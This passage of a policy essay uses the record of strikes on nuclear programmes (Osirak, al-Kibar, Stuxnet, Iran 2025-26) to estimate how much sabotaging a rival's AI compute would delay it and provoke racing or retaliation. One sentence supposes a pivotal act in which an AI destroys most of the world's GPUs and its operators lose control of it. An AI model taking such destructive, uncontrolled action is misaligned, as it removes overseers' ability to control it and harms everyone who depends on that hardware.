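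Others think the strike was worthwhile because it delayed Iraq's programme. In his thesis *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, Peter Ford argues that it devastated the programme and drew international attention to it, though he agrees that it also made Saddam more determined to get a bomb. He thinks an attacker can get this benefit only once, because later targets would be dispersed and better protected, and the attacker would know less about them.

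Braut-Hegghammer's own findings partly support this side. She found that the attack forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, and that the new programme was grossly inefficient. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability when the Gulf War interrupted the programme in 1991.

The two sides therefore agree on much of what happened and disagree mainly about what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. If Saddam would have used it to make weapons anyway, the strike closed his easier route to a bomb and may have kept him from having one when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. If the reactor would have remained a monitored and rather aimless research project, the strike created most of the danger it was meant to remove. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence favours the second account of Iraq's programme in 1981, but archives can't show what Saddam would have decided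 in 1985.

Israel faced wide condemnation but few lasting consequences for the raid, as Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* describes. In Resolution 487, adopted unanimously on 19 June 1981, the UN Security Council strongly condemned the attack, said Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to international monitoring, but it imposed no sanctions.

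Retaliation for Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq was slow and feeble. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Libya hoped to bomb Israel's nuclear site at Dimona in return, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest in helping. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona ten years later, during the Gulf War, but came nowhere near hitting it. In 1981 Iraq was already fighting Iran and was poorly placed to fight another war, so its restraint is weak evidence of how a government not already at war would react.

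### Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. North Korea was helping to build the reactor, which had not begun to operate. George W. Bush had declined Israel's request that the United States bomb it. He thought the US Air Force could easily destroy it, but he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a country without warning or an announced justification.

Israel's 2007 raid on a suspected reactor in Syria provoked very little blowback. Syria did not strike back, and it bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep the IAEA and others from learning more. Fuhrmann notes that few leaders condemned Israel, which led some observers to conclude that other governments privately welcomed the result. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the raid until 2018. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, and a government that has hidden a project can't easily demand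 revenge for its destruction.

The attack on Syria's nuclear programme came as close to full success as any such attack has, but conditions were favourable. Syria had one essential facility, depended on a foreign supplier, and was years away from a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer argues in a brief that a country at this early stage may find the cost of starting again unacceptable and may struggle to find a willing supplier of the technology. Civil war broke out in Syria less than four years after the attack, so nobody can know whether the government would eventually have tried again.

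### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that broke centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred its effect from the number of machines Iran had replaced. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 of its basic IR-1 centrifuges. IR-1s often break, but not usually so many in so short a time.

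That was about a ninth of the 9,000 centrifuges then installed. In February 2011 the same three analysts, at the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, judged that the worm had delayed work at Natanz during 2010 and helped to slow the plant's expansion. According to passages quoted in Iran Times, it had not delayed the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium. They concluded that destroying centrifuges by cyberattack may be harder than commonly thought.

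The loss of a ninth of Iran's centrifuges may still have mattered more than its size suggests. The institute estimated that Iran had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s. Iran had 9,000 installed and had already lost about 1,000 to ordinary breakage and 1,000 more to the worm, which left materials for perhaps 1,000 to 4,000 more. Sabotage does more lasting harm when the victim can't easily buy or build replacements.

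Concealment worked for a while because Iran could blame its centrifuge failures on bad engineering. After security researchers found the worm in 2010, Iran's government admitted that somebody had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, an admission that *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, calls out of character. Iran did not retaliate with force, but it became much more active in cyberspace in the following years. American officials blamed it for an attack in 2012 that wiped some 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and in 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians over attacks that had disrupted the websites of American banks between 2011 and 2013. It is uncertain how much of this Stuxnet provoked, because the United States was also tightening sanctions on Iran in those years and the Iranian government might have built up its cyber forces in any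 case.

### The June 2025 strikes on Iran

The most extensive attempt to destroy a nuclear programme from the air began on 13 June 2025, when Israel started 12 days of bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites. The United States joined near the end, striking Natanz, Fordow (an enrichment plant inside a mountain) and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout, and at a US air base in Qatar after the American strikes.

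The Israeli and U.S. strikes on Iran did very large physical damage. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities* lists 102 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) in the main underground plant at Natanz before the attack, 83 of them running. The IAEA first judged that the opening strikes had not reached this plant, but four days later it reported signs of direct hits on the underground halls. Albright's *Post-Attack Assessment of Israeli and U.S. Strikes on Iranian Nuclear Facilities* concluded that the campaign had "effectively destroyed" Iran's centrifuge enrichment programme and severely damaged the facilities for making the weapon itself. He expected Iran to need a long time to regain anything like its earlier capability.

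Estimates of the delay are more modest. Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could probably build a bomb within three to six months if it chose to. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, according to Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, which cites anonymous sources. That is a delay of roughly six months. The Pentagon had said in July 2025 that the strikes set the programme back by one to two years.

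These figures and Albright's could both be right, because they measure different things. Albright was describing the time Iran needs to restore an industry, while the intelligence estimate covers the time Iran needs to build a single crude weapon once it decides to. For that, Iran may need only the uranium it has already enriched and a small plant to enrich it further, rather than a restored industry.

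The main thing the strikes on Iran failed to deal with was its enriched uranium. The IAEA calculated that, before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. With further enrichment, that would be enough for ten bombs. The agency thinks about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan but has not been able to check. Cyprus Mail's *West presses Iran to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported in November 2026 that Iran had not said what became of the material. Four Western governments on the agency's board pressed Iran that month to let inspections resume, and complained that inspectors had been unable to track the uranium for a year and a half.

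Just before the war, Iran had also told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors have never visited. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*, and in November 2026 it said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant.

### Inspectors and the war of 2026

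Inspectors could visit Iran's enrichment plants regularly until the strikes. Since then Iran has let them into the undamaged power station at Bushehr but not into any of the bombed sites. It says the United States would inevitably learn what they found and could use it to plan further attacks. The four Western powers call this stonewalling and say there is no technical obstacle to the inspectors' return. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported that in September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, for the first time in twenty years.

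Whatever Iran's real motive, its stated reason would make sense for any government in its position, because a list of surviving equipment would show an attacker what to hit next. This is a problem for MAIM, which relies on sabotage as a deterrent and requires the saboteur to see the rival's progress. In Iran, an attack that hit nearly all its known targets caused outsiders to lose most of their view of the programme.

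The June 2025 strikes did not settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme for long. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, partly to stop it from getting a bomb, and the first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, its supreme leader. Iran choked off the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes, and hit commercial data centres as well as military bases in the region. The sides agreed a truce on 7 April and signed a memorandum in June. *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (WPLG, 2026) reports that a draft read to journalists by officials required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium. Days after the signing, Iran said that inspectors still could not enter the bombed sites, and in July, after an exchange of fire, Donald Trump declared the ceasefire over.

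American intelligence analysts concluded that month that the continuing strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). In mid-November, American aircraft were still striking Iranian missile sites, Bahrain and Kuwait were shooting down incoming drones and missiles, and talks had stalled.

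This second round of fighting did little to delay Iran's nuclear programme further. Israel hit several nuclear facilities, but the campaign concentrated on conventional forces, and after two months of war the American estimate of the time Iran would need to build a bomb was still nine months to a year. Ynetnews infers that a large further delay may require destroying or removing the enriched uranium.

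Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in October 2026 that he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to a November report in Asharq Al-Awsat. But his inspectors can't enter them, and Iran may not want to rebuild in places its enemies have already bombed. In December 2025 Iran began digging a large fortified complex into a mountain between Isfahan and Natanz, and it has expanded the work quickly since. Gulf News' *Iran's mysterious underground complex* reports that the Institute for Science and International Security, which found the site in satellite images, does not know what it is for and has no evidence linking it to the uranium. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says Iran built its underground nuclear sites because of the threat of attack.

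As far as outsiders know, Iran had not built a nuclear weapon by late November 2026. This is limited evidence that the strikes held it back, because Iran had not built one before the strikes either, when American analysts thought it needed only three to six months to do so. The strikes clearly increased the time Iran would need to build a bomb. They may also have made Iran more likely to build one, and since the inspectors left, other governments have been much less likely to notice if it does.

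### Statistical studies

Four famous cases are a small sample, and people choose them because they are famous. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps tried to collect every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They then looked for what set these cases apart from the many in which a country left a nuclear programme alone.

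Countries attacked nuclear programmes, or considered it, mainly out of fear. They were more likely to do so when they had already been in a violent conflict with the other country, when its government was highly autocratic and when the two countries' foreign-policy interests differed sharply. The link with past violence was strong (a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006). Another team reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figures. This confirms the calculation but doesn't test the choice of cases or statistical model.

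Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. This seems to conflict with several cases that Fuhrmann describes elsewhere. India dropped plans to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, once at the last minute, partly because officials feared condemnation. The United States held back from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because of the likely military costs. But the dataset includes plans that leaders seriously considered and then abandoned, so it still includes countries that the prospect of retaliation deterred late in their planning. The finding may therefore reflect which countries start planning an attack more than what makes them stop.

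*Attacking the Atom* (2011), a second study by Kreps and Fuhrmann, is more useful for judging consequences. It examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007 and separates those made in peacetime from those made during a war between the two countries. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. The wartime attacks did worse, because they often missed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, American bombs heavily damaged some Iraqi nuclear plants, but other facilities escaped because the Americans didn't know they existed or where they were.

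The Allies needed repeated attacks to disrupt Germany's supply of heavy water, a material for one type of reactor. In 1942, British commandos failed to destroy the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway. Later attacks included a bombing raid in November 1943 that set production back by a few months. In 1944, saboteurs sank a ferry that Germany was using to move the remaining stock and equipment out of the country. The Allies could keep trying because they were already at war with Germany, whereas a government that sabotages a rival in peacetime risks starting a war with each attempt.

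Kreps and Fuhrmann note that the attacks that worked came well before the target was close to a bomb, when international law is least able to justify an attack. Braut-Hegghammer's brief takes a compatible view. She suggests that an attack may well discourage a country that has barely begun, that it has mixed effects on one partway to making its own nuclear fuel, and that it may speed up one that has already mastered the process, because that country can rebuild quickly and now has a stronger motive. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis and counts only three precisely targeted attacks on record, those on the Norwegian plant, Osirak and al-Kibar.

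The Iranian case is the first real test of the last part of her hypothesis, because Iran could already enrich uranium on a large scale. The result is unclear so far. Iran has not visibly hurried towards a bomb, but it has hidden its uranium, kept inspectors out and dug new tunnels, and it could also have started a programme that nobody has detected.

### Why the record may mislead

Attackers tend to strike where they expect to succeed, so the success rate of past attacks is probably higher than a planner would get against a typical target. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one essential site, and neither was about to build a weapon. The United States considered attacking China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994, which had several protected sites or could hit back hard, and decided against it both times.

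To see how large this distortion can be, suppose there are 20 nuclear programmes. Eight have a single essential site, and attacks on them succeed 75 per cent of the time. The other twelve have many sites, and attacks on them succeed 25 per cent of the time. If governments attack six of the concentrated programmes and two of the dispersed ones, they should expect five successes in eight attempts, or about 63 per cent. Attacking all 20 would succeed 45 per cent of the time. A government facing a rival with many sites should expect a 25 per cent chance of success, and relying on the historical rate would more than double its estimate.

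The public record of covert attacks is also skewed. If sabotage fails and the victim never notices, the saboteur has no reason to reveal it, so historians never count the attempt. Some successes also stay hidden, as Stuxnet did for months while Iran replaced its broken centrifuges. The known operations are mostly those that did visible damage and were then exposed, so a planner who learns only from them will overestimate how much sabotage achieves and how often the victim finds out.

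Fear has the opposite effect. If Fuhrmann and Kreps are right that governments attack when they feel most threatened, some attacks go ahead despite poor prospects and lower the historical success rate. Frightened governments may also attack the rivals most determined to get a bomb, who would have worked hard for one anyway. Comparing attacked countries with others would then make it look as if the attacks had caused all that determination.

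The attacks are not independent of one another either. Almost all the strikes that Fuhrmann describes hit sites in Norway, Iraq, Iran or Syria, so the sixteen attacks give a planner much less information than sixteen separate experiments would. The record supports the claim that destroying a facility usually delays a programme. It gives far less support to any specific estimate of the delay in months, or to a prediction of how a determined and powerful victim would respond.

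### Uranium facilities and AI projects

Some features of AI make it a harder target than a nuclear programme, and one makes an attack more likely to hurt bystanders.

An attack on a data centre may not destroy the software, which is the most valuable thing in it. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and its owner can easily keep copies in several places. The closest nuclear equivalent is Iran's enriched uranium, which also survived the bombing, but Iran can't duplicate its 440 kilograms. The code and the published research survive an attack too, as do the researchers unless the attacker kills them. Surviving researchers were already a problem for attacks on nuclear programmes. Iraq kept its scientists when it lost its reactor in 1981, and Saddam then hired many more.

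AI developers can also replace hardware faster than a nuclear programme usually can. Iran had to build centrifuges under sanctions from a limited supply of materials. AI developers can buy chips commercially, and routinely replace them with better ones after a few years, or they can rent capacity from somebody else. But very few factories make these chips, so a country cut off from them might recover much more slowly. New buildings and power supplies also take time.

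Civilian and military uses of AI share the same sites. Nuclear technology has some of this ambiguity, and Osirak was officially a civilian reactor. But few people outside a nuclear programme depend on an enrichment plant, and inspectors can tell a good deal about its purpose by measuring how enriched the uranium is. Uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, the limit in Iran's 2015 agreement with other powers, is suitable for power stations, and 90 per cent is suitable for bombs. Outsiders have no similar way to tell whether a building full of chips is training a dangerous model or running a bank's customer service. It may be doing both on the same day, for customers in several countries. Destroying it would therefore harm many people who have no part in the race, and some of their governments would have their own reasons to respond.

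## Estimating the delay from an incomplete attack once the rival races to recover

Outsiders can estimate the damage from an attack on AI hardware by counting the chips it destroys. A planner needs a different figure, the net delay, which is the time the attack costs the rival after subtracting whatever the rival regains by speeding up:

net delay = arrival date after the attack − arrival date without it

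The net delay from an attack can be negative. Suppose a rival would reach superintelligence in ten years, and an attack destroys two years of its progress. At its old pace, the rival would now take twelve years, but if the attack frightens it into working twice as fast, it would take six, four years fewer than if nobody had attacked.

If the rival has R years to go and the attack destroys D years of progress, the net delay falls to zero once the rival works 1 + D/R times as fast as before. In the example that is 1.2, so a 20 per cent speed-up cancels the delay. If the rival had only one year to go, it would have to work three times as fast to make up the same damage. A rival that is far from its goal and in no hurry can therefore recover much more easily than one that is nearly finished and already working at full speed. Iraq had barely begun when Israel bombed Osirak, and historians argue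 more about whether that attack backfired than they do about any other nuclear case.

### A model of lost compute

A four-part quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how long the United States or China would take to recover from physical attacks on its compute.

1. *A target.* The modeller chooses the amount of compute that would be enough to train the AI the attacker wants to prevent. The amount is in "effective" compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If a new algorithm does the same job with half the computation, every existing chip counts double.
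2. *A forecast of each country's compute.* This starts from a forecast of world supply by Romeo Dean and divides it between countries with data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. China has about 14 per cent of the world's compute in the starting estimates, and the modeller lowers this to 9 per cent by the date of the attack, expecting some of its import routes to close.
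3. *A model of software progress.* Researchers need chips to run experiments, so a country that loses chips also improves its algorithms more slowly. The returns diminish, however. Losing half the chips costs much less than half the research, and the damage becomes severe only as the loss approaches 100 per cent. This part comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.
4. *A changed timeline.* The modeller removes some compute at a chosen date, runs the forecast again, and compares the dates on which the two paths reach the target. The gap is the delay.

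The modeller then varies the share of compute destroyed, whether the attack also cuts the supply of new compute, whether the attack happens once or continues, and whether the victim's government concentrates the remaining compute.

In this model, extensive attacks delay AI development by roughly one to five years. Destroying 90 per cent of a country's existing compute causes little delay on its own, because on current trends each year adds more compute than the year before. Attacks that also cut the future supply cause longer delays. But no modelled attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years, even when the attacker kept destroying new compute as it arrived. Such continued destruction would be an open-ended war, which the modeller expects would make peace much harder to reach.

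Attacks cause the longest delays when they come early, before the rival has installed most of the compute it will need, but that is also when the evidence that the rival is dangerous is weakest. Early attacks are also doubtful under my formula for the speed-up, because a rival with many years left needs only a modest acceleration to make up the delay.

Governments under attack can also concentrate their remaining compute. In the model, the victim gives its leading AI company 90 per cent of its surviving compute and of the compute it builds later. The company stops serving customers, which took up 37 per cent of its compute before the attack, and uses all its compute for research. This nearly cancels the effect of even a combined attack on existing compute and future supply. After a weaker attack, it can leave the leading project with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

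### The assumptions behind these numbers

The most important assumption is that the victim keeps investing on its original schedule. The modeller expects an attack to deter private investors and insurers, since a billion-dollar building that might be destroyed is a poor risk. The government might well provide the money instead if it took the attack as evidence that the project was worth funding. Without government funding, the delay would be longer than the model estimates.

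The model also assumes that each attack destroys its assigned share of compute. Mazarr thinks the threat behind MAIM isn't credible, because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. If he is right, the model's delays are maximums that an actual attacker would rarely achieve, and a partial failure with a shorter delay is more likely.

The modeller's third assumption is that AI will speed up AI research so much that better algorithms soon make up for missing chips. If software progress is slower, an attack would cause a longer delay, but superintelligence would also arrive later, so there would be less reason to attack now.

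The model probably makes concentration too easy, because the government acts in the same month as the attack and nobody resists. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes AI agents already managing complex work in emergency response, transport, banking and health care. A government that gave nine-tenths of its compute to one laboratory would have to take much of it from services like these just after an attack. It might give the laboratory only half, or take a year to reach nine-tenths.

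### A worked example

A simple calculation reproduces the main effects. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and the total doubles every year. Its leading project has a fifth of this, or 20 units. An attack destroys 90 units, leaving the country with 10 and the project with 2.

How long the project takes to get back to 20 units depends on whether new chips keep arriving as planned (100 units in the first year, 200 in the second) or the country can only double what it has left. It also depends on whether the government gives the project nine-tenths of everything.

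| | New chips arrive as planned | The country doubles only what is left |
|---|---|---|
| The project keeps its one-fifth share | 11 months | 3 years 4 months |
| The project gets nine-tenths | 2 months | 14 months |

In the first column, the attack's effect is large at first and then fades. The country has 110 units instead of 200 after one year, and 710 instead of 800 after three. A project that kept its one-fifth share and needed 80 units would have had them in two years without the attack, and now gets them about three and a half months late.

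With nine-tenths of the compute, the same project reaches 80 units in about ten months, 14 months earlier than it would have without the attack. This comparison holds only if the government would otherwise have left the compute where it was. If it was going to concentrate its compute next year anyway, a planner should count only the time saved by concentrating it earlier as the rival's gain.

The second column shows what an attacker gains if the victim can't replace its chips on schedule. The country then stays 3 years and 4 months behind its old path for good, because both paths double every year. If better algorithms also double the value of each chip every year, effective compute grows fourfold a year, and a tenfold loss sets the country back only about 1 year and 8 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage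 to about one to two years, which is similar, although that estimate concerns a standing lead and not a sudden loss.

The same arithmetic applies to a pivotal act that stops partway. If an AI destroyed 90 per cent of the world's GPUs and its operators then lost control of it, the owners of the remaining 10 per cent would follow one of these recovery paths and would have strong reason to hurry.

### Responses that the model leaves out

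The model covers only chips, but a government that had just been attacked would do more than buy them. The modeller describes several of these other responses but does not quantify them.

The victim would probably harden its sites and spread them out. Developers currently concentrate their chips in very large data centres because communication, power supply and regulation all favour it. Dispersal would therefore slow them down somewhat, but it would also make the next attack less effective.

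Military or intelligence agencies might take over the leading project. Security rules could slow the researchers down, but the agencies would bring money and urgency, and they would want the AI to produce defences against further attacks and weapons to retaliate with. The attacker would then face a project aimed directly at it instead of a company selling software.

The rival would probably become more secretive after an attack, as Iran did, and the attacker would struggle to judge whether the attack had worked. The two sides could also disagree about who is now ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles. A rival that overestimates the attacker's lead may race harder than the real gap justifies.

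A rival can also recover by stealing models. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to, and could stay competitive that way even if its own industry fell behind. Theft helps a country that is behind much more than it helps the leader, which has no better model to steal. So sabotage may delay a follower less than the compute figures imply.

The victim may respond by spending less effort on safety, which matters more than its other responses for the risk of losing control. Suppose a project has 12 months to go and devotes 20 per cent of its work to safety, or 2.4 months of safety work. An attack delays it by six months, so it now has 18 months, but it cuts the safety share to 10 per cent to catch up and does only 1.8 months of safety work. To still do 2.4 months, it would have to spend at least about 13 per cent of its work on safety. Researchers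 outside the project gain six months, but whether that makes up for the lost safety work depends on how much of the useful work needs access to the project's own systems.

### When a setback makes a rival race

The largest uncertainty in these estimates is whether a victim would race to recover. Researchers at RAND have studied the incentives with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

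Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents shared catastrophes such as losing control of the AI. Each has an even chance of being first if they choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half.

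A country whose rival is being cautious gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the value of coming first. If it is larger than the shared cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. If the shared cost is larger, they are in a coordination game. Mutual caution and mutual racing are then both stable, and the result depends on what each country expects the other to do.

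If A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 18, accelerating adds 0.2 to a country's chance of being first, which is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. That is less than 18, so if both countries are cautious, neither has a reason to accelerate. If one accelerates, though, the other should too, because it loses 18 either way and accelerating raises its chance of coming first from 30 to 50 per cent.

The RAND game doesn't include sabotage, but an attack would plausibly change every quantity in it. The victim has learned that the attacker is willing to use force, so coming second looks worse. If B falls from 20 to 0, accelerating is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is more than 18, so a country that was cautious now races.

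An attack also changes how much racing would help. A country with a comfortable lead may improve its chances very little by hurrying, but if an attack wipes out that lead, the contest becomes close and hurrying matters a great deal. A much larger setback can make racing less useful. If the victim is so far behind that racing would add only 0.05 to its chance of coming first, racing is worth 5 in the example, far below the cost. By this reasoning, a modest setback is the most likely to start a race, and an incomplete attack tends to produce a modest setback.

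Finally, the victim has to guess whether the attacker will race. If it thinks the attacker struck in order to pull ahead, its best reply in this game is to race as well. It might believe otherwise if the attacker had visibly stopped its own project and invited inspectors in. Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification for this reason: caution by one side helps only if the other side can see it. (Developers who learned that a laboratory was planning a pivotal act would face a similar choice.)

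The researchers also let the countries choose again in each round, with a probability p that AGI does not arrive in that round. Countries then care about what they earn in the meantime. Let C be what each earns per round when both are cautious, and F what a country earns when it accelerates alone. If neither country reacts to the other's past behaviour, mutual caution is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

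In the example after the attack, the second bracket is 20 − 18 = 2. Suppose caution gives a slightly higher payoff in the meantime, so that C − F = 1. If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 2 and caution collapses, but at 10 per cent it is about 0.2 and caution holds. Delaying AGI can therefore make bargaining easier, provided the victim expects to do better in the short run by being cautious than by accelerating alone. If accelerating is also better in the short run, delay does not help in this way.

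These results carry over only partly, because the model assumes that the two countries are identical and have the same information, and neither would be true after an attack. The model also assumes that the shared cost is the same whether one country races or both do. If a second racer adds to the danger, a frightened victim has more reason to hold back than the model implies.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse in these models. Repetition can support cooperation in the other RAND paper, though, so a planner can't count on it to ease the competition. In Root's models, cooperation becomes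 possible once the players take into account shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

In both RAND papers, the outcome depends heavily on how much the two governments fear AI itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a reason why their fear of each other may still outweigh their fear of AI.

 That 2025 paper compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff. A state considering a nuclear first strike should go ahead only if the prize is worth more than

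(I + (1 − π)D)/π

where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of trying. If retaliation is nearly certain, π is close to zero and the required prize becomes enormous, so both sides can afford to wait. In the AI race, the country that comes second has no such protection, on the paper's assumption that the winner will dominate it completely. And if the winner loses control of its AI, the second country suffers the full disaster anyway. Waiting makes it no safer, so an attack that knocks it into second place gives it a strong reason to take risks.

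That argument depends mostly on the assumption of complete domination, which many people doubt. Rendall and his co-authors also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they advise the United States to avoid provoking it into a race. If they are right, a small acceleration would cancel the delay from attacking China's projects now. An attack on a country already racing as fast as it could would provoke less acceleration.

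### Is a short delay worth having?

Even a short delay could matter to a rival because the leads involved are small. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025. A net delay of six months would turn that clear American lead into a tie, which might be enough for a rival that feared a decisive American advantage. The attacker would have to count its own losses, though. The modeller expects that a Chinese attack on American compute would also damage China's chip supply, which depends heavily on imports.

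A few months can also matter for diplomacy. If two governments have a 20 per cent chance of reaching an agreement in any given year, a six-month delay adds about an 11 per cent chance of one, and a three-year delay about 49 per cent. A third country might also use the time to press both sides. But these figures hold only if the attack doesn't change the chance of agreement. If it cut the yearly chance from 20 per cent to 5, a three-year delay would add only about 14 per cent, and the attack would also have spoiled talks that might otherwise have taken place.

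How much a delay helps alignment research depends on what is holding the research back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes, and then disputes, the argument of some supporters of racing that alignment progress comes mostly from studying and using the most advanced systems. If that argument were right, an attack that stopped work on those systems would also stop much of the alignment research, and researchers would face the same problems six months later. If researchers mainly need time to understand the systems they already have, six extra months could help a great deal. The paper says "carefully crafted deterrence measures" are "perhaps" an alternative to racing, but puts more weight on cooperation.

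The modeller is more pessimistic about how useful the time gained by an attack would be. A government that has just lost its data centres is likely to spend the following months on recovery and defence, and if it wins the race, it has less reason to be generous to the country that attacked it. Time gained by force may be worth much less per month than time gained by agreement, which lets both sides slow down and work on safety. A planner should therefore discount the net delay before comparing it with the harm the attack does.

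## Judging the risk of retaliation

A government that loses data centres to an attack will try to rebuild them, and it will also consider hitting back. How much harm the attacker should expect from that depends on four things:

expected harm = chance the victim notices × chance it blames the attacker × chance it retaliates × harm the retaliation does

Each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. Nobody can hide an air raid, so the first two probabilities are close to one for bombing, but the victim may never notice a covert attempt. The formula has no term for whether the attack worked. A failed attack gains the attacker nothing, but the victim can still notice it, trace it and retaliate.

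The formula also omits the harm that follows if the victim blames somebody else, or if its retaliation provokes a further response. Both matter a great deal for covert sabotage, which otherwise looks like the safest option.

### What pushes a government to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the race for AGI makes war more likely. They identify four variables that push a government towards a preventive attack or away from one:

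1. The expected shift in the balance of power, including its size, its speed and how long it would last.
2. How well each preventive option would work.
3. What each option would cost.
4. How inevitable conflict with the rival seems, either as a war or as extortionate demands once the rival is stronger.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes a finding that the odds of an attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The odds rise further if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a government that is behind can hope to catch up, so it has less reason to attack.

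A simple inequality puts the four variables together. A government has reason to attack if

L × q × s > c

where L is what it would lose if the rival became much stronger and exploited its strength, q is the chance that the rival would do so, s is the share of the loss that an attack would prevent, and c is the cost of attacking.

The same inequality applies when a sabotaged government decides whether to attack its rival's AI projects in return. Suppose that before the sabotage, L is 100, q is 0.3, s is 0.5 and c is 20. The left side is 15, which is less than c, so the government doesn't attack. After the sabotage, the government thinks its rival is twice as likely to exploit any advantage, so q is 0.6, the left side is 30, and attacking looks worthwhile. Neither the technology nor the government's ability to attack has changed. A sabotage attempt that did no damage would have the same effect,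 because it would still change what the government believes about its rival.

Burdette and Demelash judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI would have better means of attack than its target, so it could attack more effectively and with fewer losses.

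MAIM relies on attacks by a state that is behind, which Burdette and Demelash consider less likely than attacks by a state that is ahead. A rival that agrees with them will find the threat less frightening. A pivotal act by a government would be an extreme case of an attack by a state that is ahead, because it aims to stop everyone else from building what the first developer already has. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think preventive conflict is much more likely than Burdette and Demelash do.

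### How much depends on what leaders believe

All four variables concern what leaders expect, and their expectations may be wrong. Karl Mueller makes this point in his essay in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even if AGI could never disarm a nuclear power, a government might launch a preventive attack because it feared being disarmed. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that such a government may feel an "imperative to strike first".

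Tabletop exercises at RAND give this some support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one in which players advised an imaginary American president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Later an American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked the government for support. Across six runs, players who thought AGI would give a lasting first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They also considered more seriously options that could undermine stability between the two countries. Players who worried more about AI safety itself were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

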